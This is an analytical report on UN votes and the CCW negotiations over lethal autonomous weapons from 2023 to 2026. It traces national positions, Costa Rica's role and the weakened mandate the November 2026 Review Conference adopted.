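| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 78/241 | 79/62 | 80/57 |
| Main result | Report on states' views | Two days of talks in New York | Call on CCW parties to complete elements |
| Sponsors | 43 | 28 | 31 |
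| First Committee | 164–5–8 | 161–3–13 | 156–5–8 |
| General Assembly | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |

Russia's position never changed. In 2023 its representative said that Russia opposed any binding treaty on autonomous weapons and any moratorium on developing them, so a softer draft was unlikely to win its vote.

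The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third. In 2023 it had objected to a process that competed with Geneva and to an early start to treaty negotiations. The 2025 text should have satisfied the first objection, because the sponsors sent the work back to Geneva, but its wording on future negotiations was harder for the United States to accept. A new administration had also taken office in January 2025, which may explain the change in its vote more than the wording does.

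The large majorities are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they seem. The 2023 majority included governments that wanted a report but no negotiations. The 2025 majority is stronger evidence because that year's resolution mentions negotiations, though a state could vote for it and still insist that any negotiations take place by consensus.

### The dispute over New York and Geneva

Opponents argued that the New York discussions duplicated the CCW's work and would weaken it. Russia's representative called the Geneva group the "only and best forum" in 2023. He said that all the key states working on the technology took part there, and that the group struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and countries' legitimate defence interests. In his view, the Assembly's draft upset that balance by dwelling on risks and ignoring the weapons' uses, for example against terrorists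 and mines. The United States said that the Geneva talks bring together military, legal and technical experts as well as diplomats.

Some governments that were much more open to regulation also worried about duplication. In May 2025, Australia's delegate spoke for 21 states (listed in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). According to Acheson, these states argued that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". Six of the 21 (Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg) had co-sponsored the 2023 resolution, which requested a report, but none of them sponsored the 2024 or 2025 text. They most likely stopped because of the move to hold talks in New York.

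The sponsors replied that the two forums complemented each other. Resolution 79/62 stated that the consultations should take place "in full complementarity with" the expert group and support its mandate. Austria (2025) told the May meeting that the New York discussion was a bridge to the work in Geneva and might lead more states to join the CCW or attend as observers. In 2023, Indonesia and Argentina had similarly welcomed the chance to hear from countries that do not usually take part in the CCW.

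This reply's argument about participation is strong. More than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW and can attend only as observers, with no say in its decisions. Almost every country already has diplomats in New York, while a small state may have nobody to spare for a week of technical talks in Geneva. The May 2025 consultations also covered policing and bias, so they did more than repeat the Geneva sessions.

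The argument about balance is harder to dismiss, because the main military powers help draft possible rules in Geneva, though they can also block them there. Egypt's representative complained in 2023 that progress there was minimal because some states believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology. Brazil told the May 2025 meeting that states were behaving as if each had a veto over the substance and even the agendas of talks.

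The choice of forum can't be the main issue for Russia, which opposes a binding treaty in any forum. The objection is more convincing from Germany or Italy. The 2025 draft met much of their concern by asking the CCW to finish its work and scheduling no further talks in New York, but neither country returned as a sponsor.

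## The 2026 target and what became of it

The 2026 target comes from *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief that António Guterres published in July 2023. He recommended that states conclude a two-tier treaty by 2026. It would ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. The recommendation was not binding on governments.

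News reports sometimes describe the target differently. ABC News wrote in November 2026 that Guterres had set a deadline for "launching negotiations", but his call was to finish them. Stop Killer Robots reported that he repeated that call in his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. A conference that opened treaty talks in late 2026 would have missed his deadline by a year or more.

### Who repeated the date

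In October 2023 Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, jointly urged governments to start negotiating a treaty and to finish by 2026. In his report the next year he warned that "time is running out". According to the American radio station WZDM, he restated the deadline when states met in New York in May 2025 and called machines able to kill without human control "morally repugnant". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Spoljaric Egger was still calling for a binding instrument in August 2026. States had not begun to negotiate one, with four months of the year left.

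There is no clear evidence that Chan Valverde ever named 2026 in the First Committee. She came closest on 10 October 2023, when she cited the joint call, which included that date. On 8 October 2025 she said that time was running out to adopt a binding instrument, much as Guterres had. Delegates who knew his deadline, then less than 15 months away, would have understood the reference.

Chan Valverde was vague about the deadline, in keeping with the resolution Costa Rica was co-sponsoring that autumn, which also left out the date. She supported the treaty Guterres wanted and shared his sense of urgency, but she did not visibly campaign for his 2026 deadline.

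### Costa Rica replaces its ambassador

Costa Rica's new president, Laura Fernández, chose the businessman Boris Marchegiani to represent the country at the UN in New York. She defended the choice at her weekly press conference on 3 June 2026, the Costa Rican broadcaster Teletica reported (Herrera, 2026, *¿Por qué Laura Fernández nombró en embajadas a personas sin carrera diplomática?*). Marchegiani had helped finance the Pueblo Soberano party and had paid for billboards demanding the resignation of senior officials who opposed the previous president, Rodrigo Chaves.

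When reporters asked about his diplomatic experience, Fernández answered that he was an energy specialist and a respected figure in the tourism industry. She said she wanted a change of direction and that Costa Rica's representatives at the UN had been spending their time on "gender ideology", pronouns and same-sex marriage. She no longer wanted the country in forums on rights and diversity because she considered it already up to date on those issues. In the remarks Herrera quotes, she did not mention weapons or name Chan Valverde.

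The change may still have affected Costa Rica's case for a treaty, because Chan Valverde had first raised autonomous weapons in the First Committee as an example of discrimination by algorithms. An ambassador can't easily repeat that argument if his president wants no more of these debates, but he could still argue that a machine should not decide whom to kill.

Chan Valverde most likely handed over to Boris Marchegiani between early June and late September, but the exact date is unclear. On 3 June Fernández spoke of the people at the UN as still being there. By late September Marchegiani was the "new" ambassador, according to La Nación's *Boris Marchegiani, embajador de Costa Rica, paga publicidad en Facebook*, a report on the advertisements he bought to promote his General Assembly speech of 28 September.

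Arnoldo André, who had announced the first draft resolution as foreign minister in 2023, also changed posts, becoming ambassador to the Organization of American States. Villalobos (2026) reported in *Canciller* that André's successor, Manuel Tovar, defended the qualifications of both André and Marchegiani in July. By the end of September, Tovar had also lost his job.

Costa Rica also had a new reason to avoid quarrels with the big powers. Rebeca Grynspan, a Costa Rican, was running to succeed Guterres. Villalobos (2026) reports in *Embajador ante ONU defiende candidatura de Rebeca Grynspan* that in November Marchegiani publicly defended her against Republican members of the US Congress who wanted her candidacy vetoed. The United States and Russia can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, and both oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that the candidacy changed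 Costa Rica's policy on weapons, but it made an outspoken campaign riskier.

### The September text and the October vote

The expert group's mandate in Geneva was due to end in 2026, shortly before the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties meet about every five years to decide what to work on next. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots. But Le Poidevin (2026) of Reuters reported in March that states in the group would try only to agree by consensus on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations.

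The group reached agreement on 4 September. A United Nations transcript of a later preparatory meeting describes the result as "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", meaning that the group had agreed on some of the contents of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be a treaty. The text contains a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

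The text also affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. If so, Russia and the United States accepted the standard that Chan Valverde had used in her speech of 8 October 2025, presumably because the text did not oblige anyone to apply it. Campaigners told the station that the two countries and their allies had pushed to weaken the text. They also complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly, which the ICRC wants to ban.

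The First Committee took up the subject again in October, with Marchegiani now heading Costa Rica's mission. On 29 October the committee passed a new draft resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, in a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

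The draft urged CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. This was firmer than the previous year's text, which mentioned negotiations only as a future step, yet the draft won seven more votes in committee. But the quoted wording does not specify whether the instrument should be legally binding, and the draft again left the decision to a body that works by consensus.

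Costa Rica was not among the five states that voted against the draft. It is unclear whether it voted in favour, abstained or missed the vote, and whether it co-sponsored the text or spoke on it. A vote in favour is by far the most likely, given the size of the majority and Costa Rica's sponsorship of the three earlier resolutions. Even so, voting for the draft would be a smaller commitment than helping to launch the first resolution, as Costa Rica did.

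### The proposals for the Review Conference

Governments went into the Review Conference with very different ideas of what the CCW should do next. The table compares the main proposals with the mandate that states adopted.

| | Work | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | 25 days of negotiations | Draft protocol in 2027 | Binding |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru | 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 | Binding |
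| Russia and the United States | Open-ended discussions | None | Voluntary guidelines |
| Adopted on 21 November | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | 2028 | Undecided |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Costa Rica was not one of them, although Austria and Mexico had been its partners on the 2023 resolution. It was no longer among the governments leading the effort, but its absence doesn't prove that it had changed its position, because many supporters of a treaty were also missing from the group.

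Schialer, who was to chair the conference committee responsible for the mandate, published his draft on 23 October. It gave opponents an extra year but kept the protocol. Treaty supporters wanted more. Egypt asked for a fixed timeframe, and Norway asked for a strong mandate covering both prohibitions and regulations. Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, whose most recent protocol dates from 2003.

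In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC also urged states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised them to use the CCW's majority procedure if consensus failed.

None of these proposals could have met Guterres's target. Even the fastest would have produced only a draft in 2027, which governments would then have had to adopt and ratify.

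### The conference of 16–21 November

On the conference's first morning, before delegates had approved the agenda, Russia objected to the participation of observers, according to AFP's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026). It objected especially to the European Union, one of the CCW's main defenders. The delegates had to continue in informal meetings.

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Other accounts put the number at nearly 100 or slightly more. A diplomat told AFP that positions had moved closer as the days passed.

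The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November but went on through the night. Shortly before midnight, delegates gathered around the Russian representative during what was meant to be a brief break, and later 15 of them went to a staircase to talk quietly. Efforts to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty failed just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The conference then adopted the weaker mandate.

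The dispute was partly over wording. Some countries refused to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed to "elaborate" one, as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). "Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and its work led to a binding treaty five years later. However, that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the CCW parties agreed only on an "instrument", which can also mean a political declaration. Russia and the United States can therefore take part for two years and still insist on guidelines.

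Accounts differ on who was mainly responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The Swiss outlet Swissinfo, quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, named the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to ABC News, both countries wanted fewer limits on developing the technology. Russia objected more visibly, and one objection is enough to block a mandate, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the stronger mandate alone.

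### Different readings of the result

Thöni said that states had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", and that the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law allows them to forbid and which they can regulate. Chan Valverde had also supported this two-tier approach. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more careful. She praised a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

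The ICRC (2026) judged that the conference had failed at its main task. It regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and renewed its call for one.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it was "disappointing" and that the technology was meanwhile "racing ahead". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, saw it as two more years of delay.

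Thöni is right that the mandate goes further than the old one, because the parties have moved from collecting elements to drafting an instrument, with an end date. But the ICRC's criticism is more important, because the parties have not agreed to make new law, and any of them can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Guterres's target was missed, and even a deadline for starting treaty negotiations would have been missed, because the parties dropped the word "negotiate" to reach an agreement.

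Some campaigners concluded that supporters should leave the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) includes "We must take the issue elsewhere" in its headline. One route is the General Assembly, where the October majority was large but voted for negotiations inside the CCW. Another is the majority procedure in Article 8 of the CCW, which requires the agreement of about 65 parties. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted would be enough if at least two-thirds of them were CCW parties willing to go ahead without Russia and the United States. Many may not be, because a government can want a binding treaty and still think it worth little without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.
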